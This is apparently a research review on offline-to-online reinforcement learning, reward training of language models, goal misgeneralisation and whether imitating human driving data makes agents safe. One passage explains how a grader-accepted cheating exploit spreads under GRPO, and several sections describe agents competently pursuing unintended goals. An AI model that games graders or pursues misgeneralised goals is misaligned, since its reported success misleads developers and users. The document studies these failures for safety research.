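Cal-QL keeps its penalty during online training. In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti (2026) tested switching to SAC, a standard online algorithm that has no such penalty. Performance dropped at the switch in three of four tasks for Cal-QL, four of six for IQL and five of six for TD3+BC. This fits the second row of the table above, where removing CQL's penalty did more harm than keeping it.

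De Lara and Shkurti suggest that a region of bad policies separates the offline and online solutions. To look for it, they took the network's parameters before and after online training and tested policies at points along the straight line between the two. In tasks where performance had dropped after the switch to online training, the policies in the middle were worse than those at either end. In a Hopper task, three of the four methods improved steadily along the line, and the same three made the switch without a drop. Training doesn't follow a straight line, so this is only a correlation. It still makes a shortage of data a less likely cause of the drops, as does another of their tests, in which online training quickly ruined policies even when the log was large enough to learn optimal behaviour from.

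Their method, SMAC, shapes the values offline so that they already resemble those SAC would learn. SAC maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions, and its best policy is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the action gives

$$\nabla_a \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\nabla_a Q^*(s,a)$$

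At SAC's optimum, values rise in the same direction as the probability of the action. SMAC first learns which actions are common in the log's high-return trajectories, then trains the slope of $Q$ to match, so values fall as actions get further from the recorded ones.

Switching from SMAC to SAC caused no drop in performance in any of the six tasks. Among all combinations of offline and online methods, SMAC had the lowest regret in four tasks, by 34% to 58%, and came second and third in the other two. Its offline training takes about twice as long as Cal-QL's. Its performance also deteriorated in two tasks when training continued with TD3+BC, probably because TD3+BC kept copying mediocre recorded actions.

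### Why a good imitator can be a poor start

Many developers begin with a cloned policy, which has no value estimates that could be wrong. But a clone can imitate well and still give a useful action almost no probability, so it never tries that action in later training and can't learn what the action achieves.

*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) analyses the case of finitely many states and actions. If state $s$ occurs $n(s)$ times in the log, and action $a$ follows it $n(s,a)$ times, cloning gives $a$ a probability of $n(s,a)/n(s)$ in that state. Suppose a person takes an action 5% of the time in a state that occurs 20 times in the log. There is a 36% chance that the log has no example of the action in that state, in which case the clone gives the action a probability of zero there.

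Their alternative asks what the person might plausibly do, given how little the log shows. If every way of behaving was equally likely beforehand, the answer for a state with $A$ possible actions is

$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+A}$$

With ten possible actions, an action missing from 20 examples gets a probability of 3.3%. One missing from 2,000 examples gets only 0.05%, because the person probably doesn't take it. The full method, *posterior behavioural cloning*, mixes a little of this policy into the ordinary clone. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture keeps cloning's performance guarantee, up to a constant factor. Adding the same randomness in every state would also cover the missing actions, but it would make the policy worse in states where the right action is already clear from the log.

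For robots, whose actions are continuous, one method trains an ensemble of networks on resampled versions of the log and adds noise to the recorded actions during training, with more noise where the networks disagree. This works only if the networks disagree where data are sparse.

#### A robot arm that practises

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm. A person operated the arm ten times to show it how to put a toy corn cob in a pot. The cloned policy then made 100 attempts at each of two tasks, and the researchers trained a value function with IQL on the successes and failures. In the final tests, the policy proposed several actions at each step and the arm carried out the one with the highest estimated value.

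| Task | Ordinary clone | After practice | Posterior clone | After practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the corn in the pot | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Pick up a banana | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

Both kinds of clone improved with practice, including on the banana, which was not in the demonstrations. The counts are small, and the posterior clone started higher. Simulation gives firmer evidence. On 16 kitchen tasks with human demonstrations, the two clones started with success rates of 22% and 24%. After 2,000 practice attempts per task, the ordinary clone succeeded 36% of the time and the posterior clone 63%.

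A further test suggests that something other than better exploration explains the result. On one simulated lifting task, the researchers had one clone gather the practice data and the other propose actions in the final test.

| Gathers the practice data | Proposes actions in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 68% |
| Ordinary | Posterior | 83% |
| Posterior | Ordinary | 29% |
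| Posterior | Posterior | 81% |

Here the posterior clone helped because it gave the value function a wider range of actions to select from; its practice data were no better. Methods that change the policy's parameters also learned faster from the posterior clone on the hardest of three simulated tasks, but in that case the effect of the wider range can't be separated from the effect of the practice data.

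### Offline training as preparation

If an agent will keep learning, perhaps developers should judge its offline training by how well it can improve afterwards, as Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They want offline training to produce a starting policy that remembers what has happened, still tries uncertain actions and corrects itself when they fail.

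A cautious method assumes the worst about anything the log leaves open. Ni and colleagues favour a Bayesian method, which averages over all the environments $M$ that fit the log:

$$\text{cautious: } \max_\pi \min_{M} J_M(\pi) \qquad\qquad \text{Bayesian: } \max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

*Adaptive Policy Prior in the Era of Experience*, a blog post about the proposal, illustrates it with an experiment from a companion paper accepted at ICML 2026. An agent has 100 pulls on two slot machines, and its log contains pulls from only the first. Suppose the first pays out 40% of the time, and the second is equally likely to have any rate from 0% to 100%. An agent that assumes the worst about the second machine never tries it and wins 40 times on average. If ten pulls were enough to learn the second machine's rate, an agent that used its first ten pulls there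 and then kept to the better machine would win about 57 times on average.

The gain depends on being able to risk the ten pulls. According to the blog post, caution is still right when a policy will not learn further, or when a failed experiment is unacceptable, as in healthcare or finance. Caution and adaptability are also not always opposed, since Cal-QL kept its values pessimistic by a sensible amount and still improved quickly.

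### Does reward training find new solutions?

Ni and colleagues extend their argument to language models, where they believe reward training mostly strengthens behaviour that the starting model already has. Much of the evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after training with automatic checkers, using a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

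$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 1%. Reward training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 0.01%. Average pass@1 rises from about 16% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51% because the model now rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at $k=128$. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Training a model to copy a stronger model's solutions did widen the range of problems it could solve.

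A model that makes many attempts can reach a right answer by luck, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) points out for problems with few possible answers. Yue and colleagues checked for this by hand on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems that the starting model had solved. The model had reasoned correctly at least once on 24 of them.

Later work on problems of this kind mostly agrees. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that the starting model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the problems that a small model had solved only after reward training. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports that trained models rarely solved problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. Much of their advantage came from finishing within the length limit and solving familiar kinds of problems more often.

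#### The case against pass@256

A model's pass@256 can fall even if the model has learned something new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that training usually makes about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is probably near 1 in 8, and pass@256 is already almost 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. In their experiment, training from the fifth to the twentieth epoch raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

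They also found problems that the trained model could solve but the starting model failed 256 times, although more problems were solved only by the starting model. Some of these gains may be chance, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Their stronger evidence is that training only on problems with no successful attempt so far raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult tests. Since there were no successes to reward, the improvement must have come from making failed answers less likely.

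#### Longer tasks

Yue and colleagues had suggested that agents acting over many turns might get past the limit, and *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) supports this. Reward training widened the range of questions requiring one search to build on another that a model could answer, but not the range of pure reasoning problems it could solve. Supervised training on the same data narrowed the range of search questions it could answer.

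Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as $k$ grew, but their individual steps were no better on average. In a multi-turn programming task, the trained model chose the better next step in 46.8% of situations, and in 67.3% when the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand. The next table shows how often each model went on to complete the task after such a mistake.

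| Task | Starting model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a grid with holes in the ice | 38.6% | 51.3% |
| Programming over several turns | 22.9% | 38.5% |

Like DAgger, reward training puts the model in the states its own mistakes lead to, but no expert labels those states. The advantage of reward training shrank or disappeared when the agents had few turns, because recovering from mistakes takes time.

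Long tasks also make it harder to distinguish selecting from discovering. If a task needs 30 good decisions in a row and a model makes each one with probability 0.6, it will succeed about once in 4.5 million attempts. If training raises each probability to 0.95, it will succeed 21% of the time. Every step was already common in the starting model, but it would not have completed the task in any practical number of attempts. Zhu and colleagues found signs of this on a test of command-line work, where the trained model's individual actions were only slightly unlikely under the starting model but its complete runs were very unlikely.

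The largest recent gain is in writing formal specifications for programs. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a supervised fine-tuned model solved 85.7% of problems within 256 attempts before reward training and 96.3% after it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, and failed on one that the starting model solved. The gap was still narrowing between 128 and 256 attempts, partly because the trained model had few problems left to solve. Even so, it is no longer true in general that reward training can't extend the range of problems a model can solve in practice. For short problems with a single answer, selection still explains most of the gain.

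### How a rare success spreads

The estimate of an exploit's spread in a buffer assumed that the model imitates its best episodes. Most language models learn from rewards by *policy gradients* instead. In GRPO, a common version, the model makes a group of $N$ attempts at one problem, and training changes the parameters in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

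where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $\tau_i$ and $\bar r$ is the group's average. Attempts that beat the average become likelier and the others less likely. If all attempts get the same reward, the group teaches nothing.

A simple case shows how the speed differs. Let $p$ be the probability of a new action that earns $\Delta$ more than the familiar one, and let a single parameter control the choice between them. With a small learning rate $\eta$, the average change per update is

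$$\Delta p \approx \eta\,\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

One factor of $p(1-p)$ reflects how often the attempts reveal a difference, and the other reflects how far a change in the parameter moves the probability. Growth is therefore very slow while $p$ is small. In units of $1/(\eta\Delta)$ updates, $p$ takes about 900 to rise from 0.1% to 1%, about 95 to rise from 1% to 10%, and about 13 to rise from 10% to 50%. An action ten times rarer takes about ten times as long to spread, whereas imitating the top 5% of a buffer would need less than one extra round to make up the same difference. Real networks share parameters between situations and use more elaborate updates, so these figures show only the shape of the curve. A reviewer who sampled episodes at random would see almost no sign of the action for most of the training, and then a sudden change.

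Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on nine million logged puzzle games by a scripted player and measured what happens to a rare action. In a typical game, a key opens a chest. If the key fails two or three times, the lock has probably changed and the player should switch to a hammer. The models copied the player's habits closely. For one kind of lock, they chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reward training changed these figures to 10% and 77%, so it strengthened whichever choice earned more reward.

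When the logged player rarely switched in time, the model usually learned to switch either for all nine kinds of obstacle or for none. Across 210 training runs, it learned to switch for none in 138, for all nine in 53, and for some in 19. In the failed runs where switches were rarest, training made them even rarer because it kept rewarding use of the key.

The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the number of groups expected to contain at least one successful switch. If an attempt switches and wins with probability $w$, a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one such success with probability $1-(1-w)^N$. A run had an even chance of learning the switch with about 35 such groups, a one in ten chance with 10, and a nine in ten chance with 80. With $w = 0.1\%$ and groups of 16, reaching 35 takes roughly 2,200 groups, or 35,000 attempts. When the switch appeared in at most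 one in 232 relevant decisions in the log, none of 90 runs learned it on the normal budget. At the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times that budget.

These results bear on the dispute between Marks and Branwen about whether one discovery can change behaviour. A single success was far from enough here. But once the model in a run learned to switch, it generalised the habit widely, even to an obstacle on which it had never tried the alternative during reward training.

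The rare action in these games was the one the designers wanted, and the largest models had only 85 million parameters. But the update formula doesn't distinguish a good solution from an exploit the grader accepts. An exploit's effect on training depends on how the other attempts in the group do. If all 16 attempts get full marks and one cheated, the model learns nothing from the group. If the other 15 fail, the cheating attempt scores 15/16 above the average, and training makes it more likely. Exploits therefore spread most easily on problems the model can't yet solve without cheating.

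## What agents do beyond their data, and whether human data makes them safe

A deployed agent will meet situations its training didn't cover, no matter how its developer combined human data with rewards. It may then act incompetently, fall back on a cautious or average action, or competently pursue something nobody intended. Human data protects against some of these outcomes better than others.

### Three outcomes outside the data

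*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to visit coloured spheres in the right order. The order changed from game to game, and a partner that knew the order led the way. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Some researchers call this kind of plain incompetence *capability misgeneralisation*.

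One example of a default behaviour comes from openpilot, driving software whose 2025 policies imitated human driving without any reward. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a newer version in HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real streets. The car often stalled and completed only 22% of its route on average. It also had the best no-collision score of the seven systems compared, because a stationary car rarely hits anything. The stalling looks more like a side effect than a response to danger, since the car's planned speed tended to decay when it followed its own plans. Kang and colleagues found networks that drift towards a constant guess. That guess is also a default, but it is cautious only if the training objective makes it so.

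In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which only reaching a coin earns a reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The training rewards were correct, but running to the end had earned the same reward as fetching the coin in every level. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

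To tell this apart from incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the agent takes. One treats it as pursuing some reward $R$, and the other as following a fixed rule $d$ with no aim:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is the prior plausibility of each reward or rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent earns little of the intended reward and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be capable of the intended task. Both definitions concern behaviour, so an agent can meet them without representing a goal internally.

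Langosco and colleagues consider goal misgeneralisation more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can reach arbitrarily bad states while an incompetent one only has accidents. In the sphere game, for example, when Shah's team replaced the partner with one that took the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points, although it could observe its losses. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Greater skill may make things worse, because an agent that plans with a biased idea of reward may pursue the wrong goal more effectively as its predictions of the world improve, according to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). The ranking matters less for a car at motorway speed, where an accident is also serious.

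### Driving tests up to 2022

Driving offers the most direct evidence on how imitation works outside the data, because researchers can test the same network in two ways. An *open-loop* test compares the network's predictions with what a human driver did. In a *closed-loop* test, the network drives, and its actions determine what it sees next.

*ChauffeurNet* (2018) trained a network on about 60 days of recorded driving. It compared a version trained only to imitate that driving (the clone) with several improved versions, using 20 variants of each situation. All versions followed lanes and stopped at stop signs. But when the car approached a curve off-centre and at an angle, the clone recovered in none of the 20 variants. Versions also trained on artificially displaced paths recovered in at least half. Two of these recovered in all 20, and their training also penalised collisions and leaving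 the road and put less weight on imitation. Yet in the open-loop test, the clone predicted the human's path more accurately than the best of the improved versions.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues at Waymo (2022) added a simple reward to imitation that penalised only getting too close to other vehicles or to the road edge. The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, and a classifier ranked the scenes by how likely they were to lead to a collision or near miss. The table shows how often each policy hit something or left the road after it was trained on the full range of scenes.

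| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 9.7% | 4.4% | 99% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 7.3% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Reward only | 5.3% | 6.7% | 78% |
| Cloning and reward | 3.7% | 3.4% | 95% |

The clone failed more than twice as often in the hardest scenes as overall, while the combined policy failed at almost the same rate in both. This is consistent with imitation working where examples are plentiful and the reward helping where they are scarce. Over all scenes, however, closed-loop imitation did best, and it used no reward. It trains the policy to resemble the human over whole drives in which the policy itself controls the car.

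The simulator complicates the comparison because other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. A car that fell behind the human's timing could therefore be hit without being at fault. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each policy, and attributed 15 of the combined policy's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's to the other vehicles' inability to react.

### Driving tests in 2026

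Gao and colleagues describe in unusual detail which training fixes which mistake. They adapted openpilot to follow a route and tested it in 433 scenes in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route. Every version in the table except the last fed openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead into a hand-written speed rule.

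| Version | Scenes scoring zero | Left the road or route | Hit something in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot as shipped | 247 | 132 | 38 |
| After more training on human logs | 91 | 56 | 15 |
| After corrections on its own driving | 35 | 16 | 15 |
| The same, without the rule for the vehicle ahead | 103 | 19 | 76 |

Human logs account for the largest single improvement, partly because they taught the model to use a route, which the shipped version couldn't do. The logs also included artificially shifted positions. A program with access to the map generated the corrections by computing a path back to the lane from wherever the car was. This is a form of DAgger, with no reward training. The corrections covered only steering, and front collisions stayed at 15. The hand-written rule kept that number low.

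Four other planners that had never trained in this simulator scored zero in 217 to 349 scenes. These results are weaker evidence about imitation, because the planners also faced unfamiliar images and one had already had some reward training.

In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) used reward indirectly. They first trained a teacher with rewards by having copies of it drive among one another. A student that saw only camera images then drove in simulation and learned to match the teacher's plans. With the same network and adaptation to real images, cloning scored 18.6 on HUGSIM, learning from the teacher's corrections on the student's own driving scored 30.1, and doing so while the student drove among copies of itself scored 33.2.

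Self-play improved on cloning human logs by more for a simple planner than for a stronger one. The simple planner's score rose from 20.7 to 33.2, while the stronger one, which picks the best of 64 candidate plans, rose only from 35.7 to 38.5. In HUGSIM's most extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause collisions, the stronger clone scored higher than the self-play car, by 32.5 to 21.6. Rowe's team found that the clone tended to drive fast and so happened to outrun the attacking vehicles, while the self-play car gave way and often got stuck. When the clone did crash, its average speed was 5.27 metres per second, against 1.95 for the self-play car, and a crash at the higher speed carries about seven times the energy.

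The clearest test of the effect of reward training involves simulated traffic rather than a car's own planner. Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) uses one network to control the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around a robotaxi, and reports results after each stage of training. Its agents collided in 1.60% of cases after cloning, 1.51% after imitation on the network's own predicted states, and 0.60% after reward training that penalised collisions. In that last stage, their average distance from the recorded paths rose from 0.74 to 0.78 metres.

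Training a network on states it had reached itself hardly reduced collisions in Baidu's study, but it removed more than half of the failures in Gao's. This may be because Baidu's network learned to return to the recorded path, even if its earlier actions had made that path unsuitable, whereas Gao's network aimed for a new path that a program worked out from the car's actual position.

*RAD-2* (2026) reports that its system, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, had a collision rate of 0.234 in safety-critical scenes, compared with 0.533 for a planner called ResAD. This is consistent with the same conclusion, but the two systems differ in other ways besides their use of reward.

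### Language agents on long tasks

A long task can take an agent outside its data even if every step is familiar. Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters in games of 25 steps. The agent could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters that ran into it. In games of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, which it had rarely had time to do in training. It then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, and ended up with fewer apples than an agent trained on long games. Training on games of 100 steps removed the problem.

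*Vending-Bench* (2025) gives language models a similar test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Each job is simple, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. *AutoVend* (2026), itself a test of vending businesses, lists several later and larger tests, including Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and its Arena version, in which several agents compete with one machine each. A seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward, so the business an agent is running in month six is largely the result of its own earlier choices. If those choices were odd, the agent is now in an odd situation that may be unlike any faced by the people in its training text.

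A poor result on such a test doesn't show whether pretraining or reward training caused it. AutoVend points out that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

Smaller experiments separate the stages better. Shah's team tested Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model trained without reinforcement learning. Their prompt contained ten conversations in which a computer asks for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were none, as in 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?", although its instructions were to give the answer once it had all the values.

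Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation, with asking at least one question as the unintended goal. Copying the format of the ten examples would explain it just as well. Either way, the model behaved in an orderly way but missed the point of the task, and this happened without reward training. They also cite InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on demonstrations and then on rewards derived from human preferences. It gave informative answers even when the information was harmful, but the example doesn't establish whether the demonstrations or the rewards caused this.

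The best way to isolate the effect of reward training is to test the same model before and after it, as Zhu and colleagues did on shorter tasks. The same comparison over a simulated year would show whether the trained agents recover from mistakes well enough to keep a business in order.

### The vase argument

Marks gave a reason to expect agents that start from a human log to be safe. Suppose people record themselves doing household tasks and never knock over a vase, because they know nobody wants broken vases. A model of the recordings should also avoid breaking vases, even if the reward the developer later chooses doesn't account for them, because breaking a vase is very unlike anything in the data. Marks expected the model to avoid other bad behaviour that a reward might encourage, such as cheating the reward, for the same reason.

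In its strongest form the argument is a piece of arithmetic. Let $E$ be the set of trajectories in which a vase breaks, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the person and the agent give to any set of trajectories. Then

$$P_{\text{agent}}(E) \;\le\; P_{\text{human}}(E) + \delta$$

If people never break vases, the agent breaks one in at most a fraction $\delta$ of its tasks. In the earlier example, based on Foster and colleagues' analysis, $\delta$ was at most 1% with 10,000 recorded trajectories, so a robot that does 100 tasks a day could break up to one vase a day. It would probably break far fewer, since most departures from human behaviour have nothing to do with vases, but the inequality doesn't guarantee that.

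The inequality also depends on the agent working in the same kinds of room as the people did and still only imitating them. Asking it for unusually high rewards or training it on its own experience changes its behaviour, and a KL penalty limits that change imperfectly.

#### Did the people behave well?

People may sometimes break vases even if the log of their work shows none broken. If they break one in every 3,333 tasks on average, a log of 10,000 tasks still has about a 5% chance of showing no broken vase. A rate that low adds little to the agent's risk, but it matters for accidents far worse than a broken vase.

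Real logs also contain a good deal of mediocre behaviour. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) used recordings of people taking over from an automated car to improve its driving model. The original model succeeded in 70.87% of difficult closed-loop scenes. Training it to imitate the takeovers directly raised this to 75.30%, and refining the takeovers before training on them raised it to 81.60%.

Developers can delete the worst recordings, but if they delete every clip in which a vase wobbles, they also delete the clips in which someone catches it. A log may also be free of accidents only because people kept well away from the vases, and then it contains no examples of careful movement around them.

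#### Does the model do what people did?

A model reproduces human behaviour reliably only where it has enough examples. Rowe's team tested planners on NAVSIM-v2, which scores a plan first from a recorded position and then from positions shifted away from it. The table compares planners cloned from human driving with the same designs trained by self-play.

| Planner | Training | Recorded positions | Shifted positions |
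|---|---|---|---|
| Produces one plan | Human logs | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| Produces one plan | Self-play | 60.9 | 45.5 |
| Picks from 64 plans | Human logs | 80.9 | 59.4 |
| Picks from 64 plans | Self-play | 77.8 | 63.5 |

For both designs, the planner trained on human logs scored higher than the self-play planner at the recorded positions but lower at the shifted ones, where people hadn't driven. Self-play differed from cloning in other ways. For example, its simplified graphics may have lowered its scores at the recorded positions, but are unlikely to have raised its scores at the shifted ones.

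#### Close to the vase

When a robot arm knocks over a vase, it is usually making an ordinary movement from the wrong place, so there is no distinct action that a model could learn to leave out. Suppose people always reached for a cup along a path that passed 20 centimetres to the left of a vase, give or take 2 centimetres. An arm that has drifted 20 centimetres to the right and then makes the usual reach will hit the vase, even though every movement in that reach is common in the log. The arm needs to move back to the left, but the log has no example of that correction because nobody's hand was ever that far to the right.

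For a driving model, the edge of a road is a case like the vase. In an example from Rowe and colleagues, a car driven by a cloned model starts near the edge, steers too little and drifts off the road, while a car driven by a self-play model slows down and returns to its lane. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the results for the ChauffeurNet clone, which did not recover in any of 20 variants.

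Drift doesn't always lead towards a vase, and an agent that drifts may return to situations its data covers. The argument is strongest when the people in the log often worked close to vases, in slightly different positions each time, because the log then shows how to avoid them. It is weakest when people were so careful that they never went near a vase.

### Is normal-looking behaviour safe?

Marks anticipated the objection that a model might do something new in a new situation. He replied that generative models seem to produce normal output even from nonsense. The image generator DALL-E 2 drew normal-looking pictures from gibberish, and GPT-3 continued nonsense questions with normal-looking text. He took this as weak evidence that an agent of this kind would behave predictably and safely in a strange situation, even if not competently.

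Predictable may well be right, but safe doesn't follow. A picture can look normal by itself, whereas an action is safe or unsafe only in a particular state. How common an action is in the log as a whole is an average over states:

$$P(a) = \sum_s d(s)\,\pi_E(a \mid s)$$

Suppose drivers hold their speed in 90% of recorded moments, but in only 1% of those with a stopped car close ahead. Holding speed is then very common overall, even though it is one of the most dangerous things to do near a stopped car. In another of the scenes that Rowe and colleagues illustrate, the cloned planner held its speed on a straight, centred course and drove into the back of a stopped car.

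The planner in *AXE* chooses every plan from a fixed set of 8,192 paths, which its developers obtained by clustering recorded driving, so every path it chooses resembles one that a person drove. It can still go through a red light, because its training labels didn't include the state of the traffic lights.

Robots react to nonsense much as Marks described. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers altered the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings in a standard set of manipulation tasks, and models' success rates fell from above 90% to 0.0%. The models went on making familiar, competent-looking grasping movements after the researchers had replaced the target with an irrelevant object, and their output didn't change when the instructions were garbled. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to conditions such as the camera's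 viewpoint, and that models tended to ignore the instructions altogether.

So a normal-looking default is safe if the common actions are harmless in whatever state the agent has reached. A robot arm that spends most of its time at rest may have a safe default. A car has no action that is safe everywhere, and even stopping can be a mistake. In one of Waymo's simulations, the policy trained only on reward slowed down in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind. (The other vehicle was replaying a recording and couldn't brake, so real traffic would be more forgiving.)

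### What would settle the question

If human data gives agents a safe default, agents that imitate people more closely should have fewer accidents, and their failures in unfamiliar situations should be mild. Otherwise, accidents should cluster in situations missing from the log, and fitting the log more closely should do little to prevent them.

The driving results mostly favour the second prediction. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), training on generated dangerous scenes cut one planner's collision rate from 52.7% to 28.2%, even though its plans moved further from the human ones. A second planner became much better at predicting human paths, but its collision rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.2%. Gao's team found that imitating human logs for longer gave the most accurate predictions within one group of models, but also the largest increase in scenes with an at-fault collision or a departure from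 the road.

These studies measure fit by the average distance from a human path, so rare states barely affect the result. Marks's claim was about a model that stays close to human behavior in every state, so the results don't refute it. But they do mean a developer can't infer safety from the usual measures of fit.

Marks also argued that human data carries values that a reward leaves out, and this claim has good support. In Waymo's experiment, the reward did not cover traffic rules or smooth driving. The policy trained on reward alone swerved, accelerated abruptly and covered only 78% of the human's distance. Adding human data made its actions resemble the recorded ones, raised the distance to 95% and roughly halved its failures across all scenes. Only one of the 40 failures the researchers examined involved running a red light.

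Human data should also protect better against elaborate harmful plans than against accidents. An accident needs only one mistake. If a harmful plan has ten steps, and the model takes each one by error 1% of the time, the whole plan would happen by chance once in $10^{20}$ attempts. This argument holds only if the model purely imitates, its errors are independent, and the plan's steps are unusual. It doesn't apply to goal misgeneralisation, where each step can be ordinary. If the CoinRun agent had learned from human players who always found the coin at the end of the level, their recordings would have left it just as unclear as the rewards did whether the goal was to get the coin or to reach the end.

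Marks proposed experiments in small grid worlds, including one where an agent can push a box into a corner and never get it out. Researchers could test which view is right by training imitators of varying accuracy on the same careful demonstrations, then starting each one at varying distances from the demonstrators' recorded positions. On Marks's view, more accurate imitators should trap the box less often wherever they start. If his critics are right, greater accuracy will help near the recorded positions but make little difference far from them.
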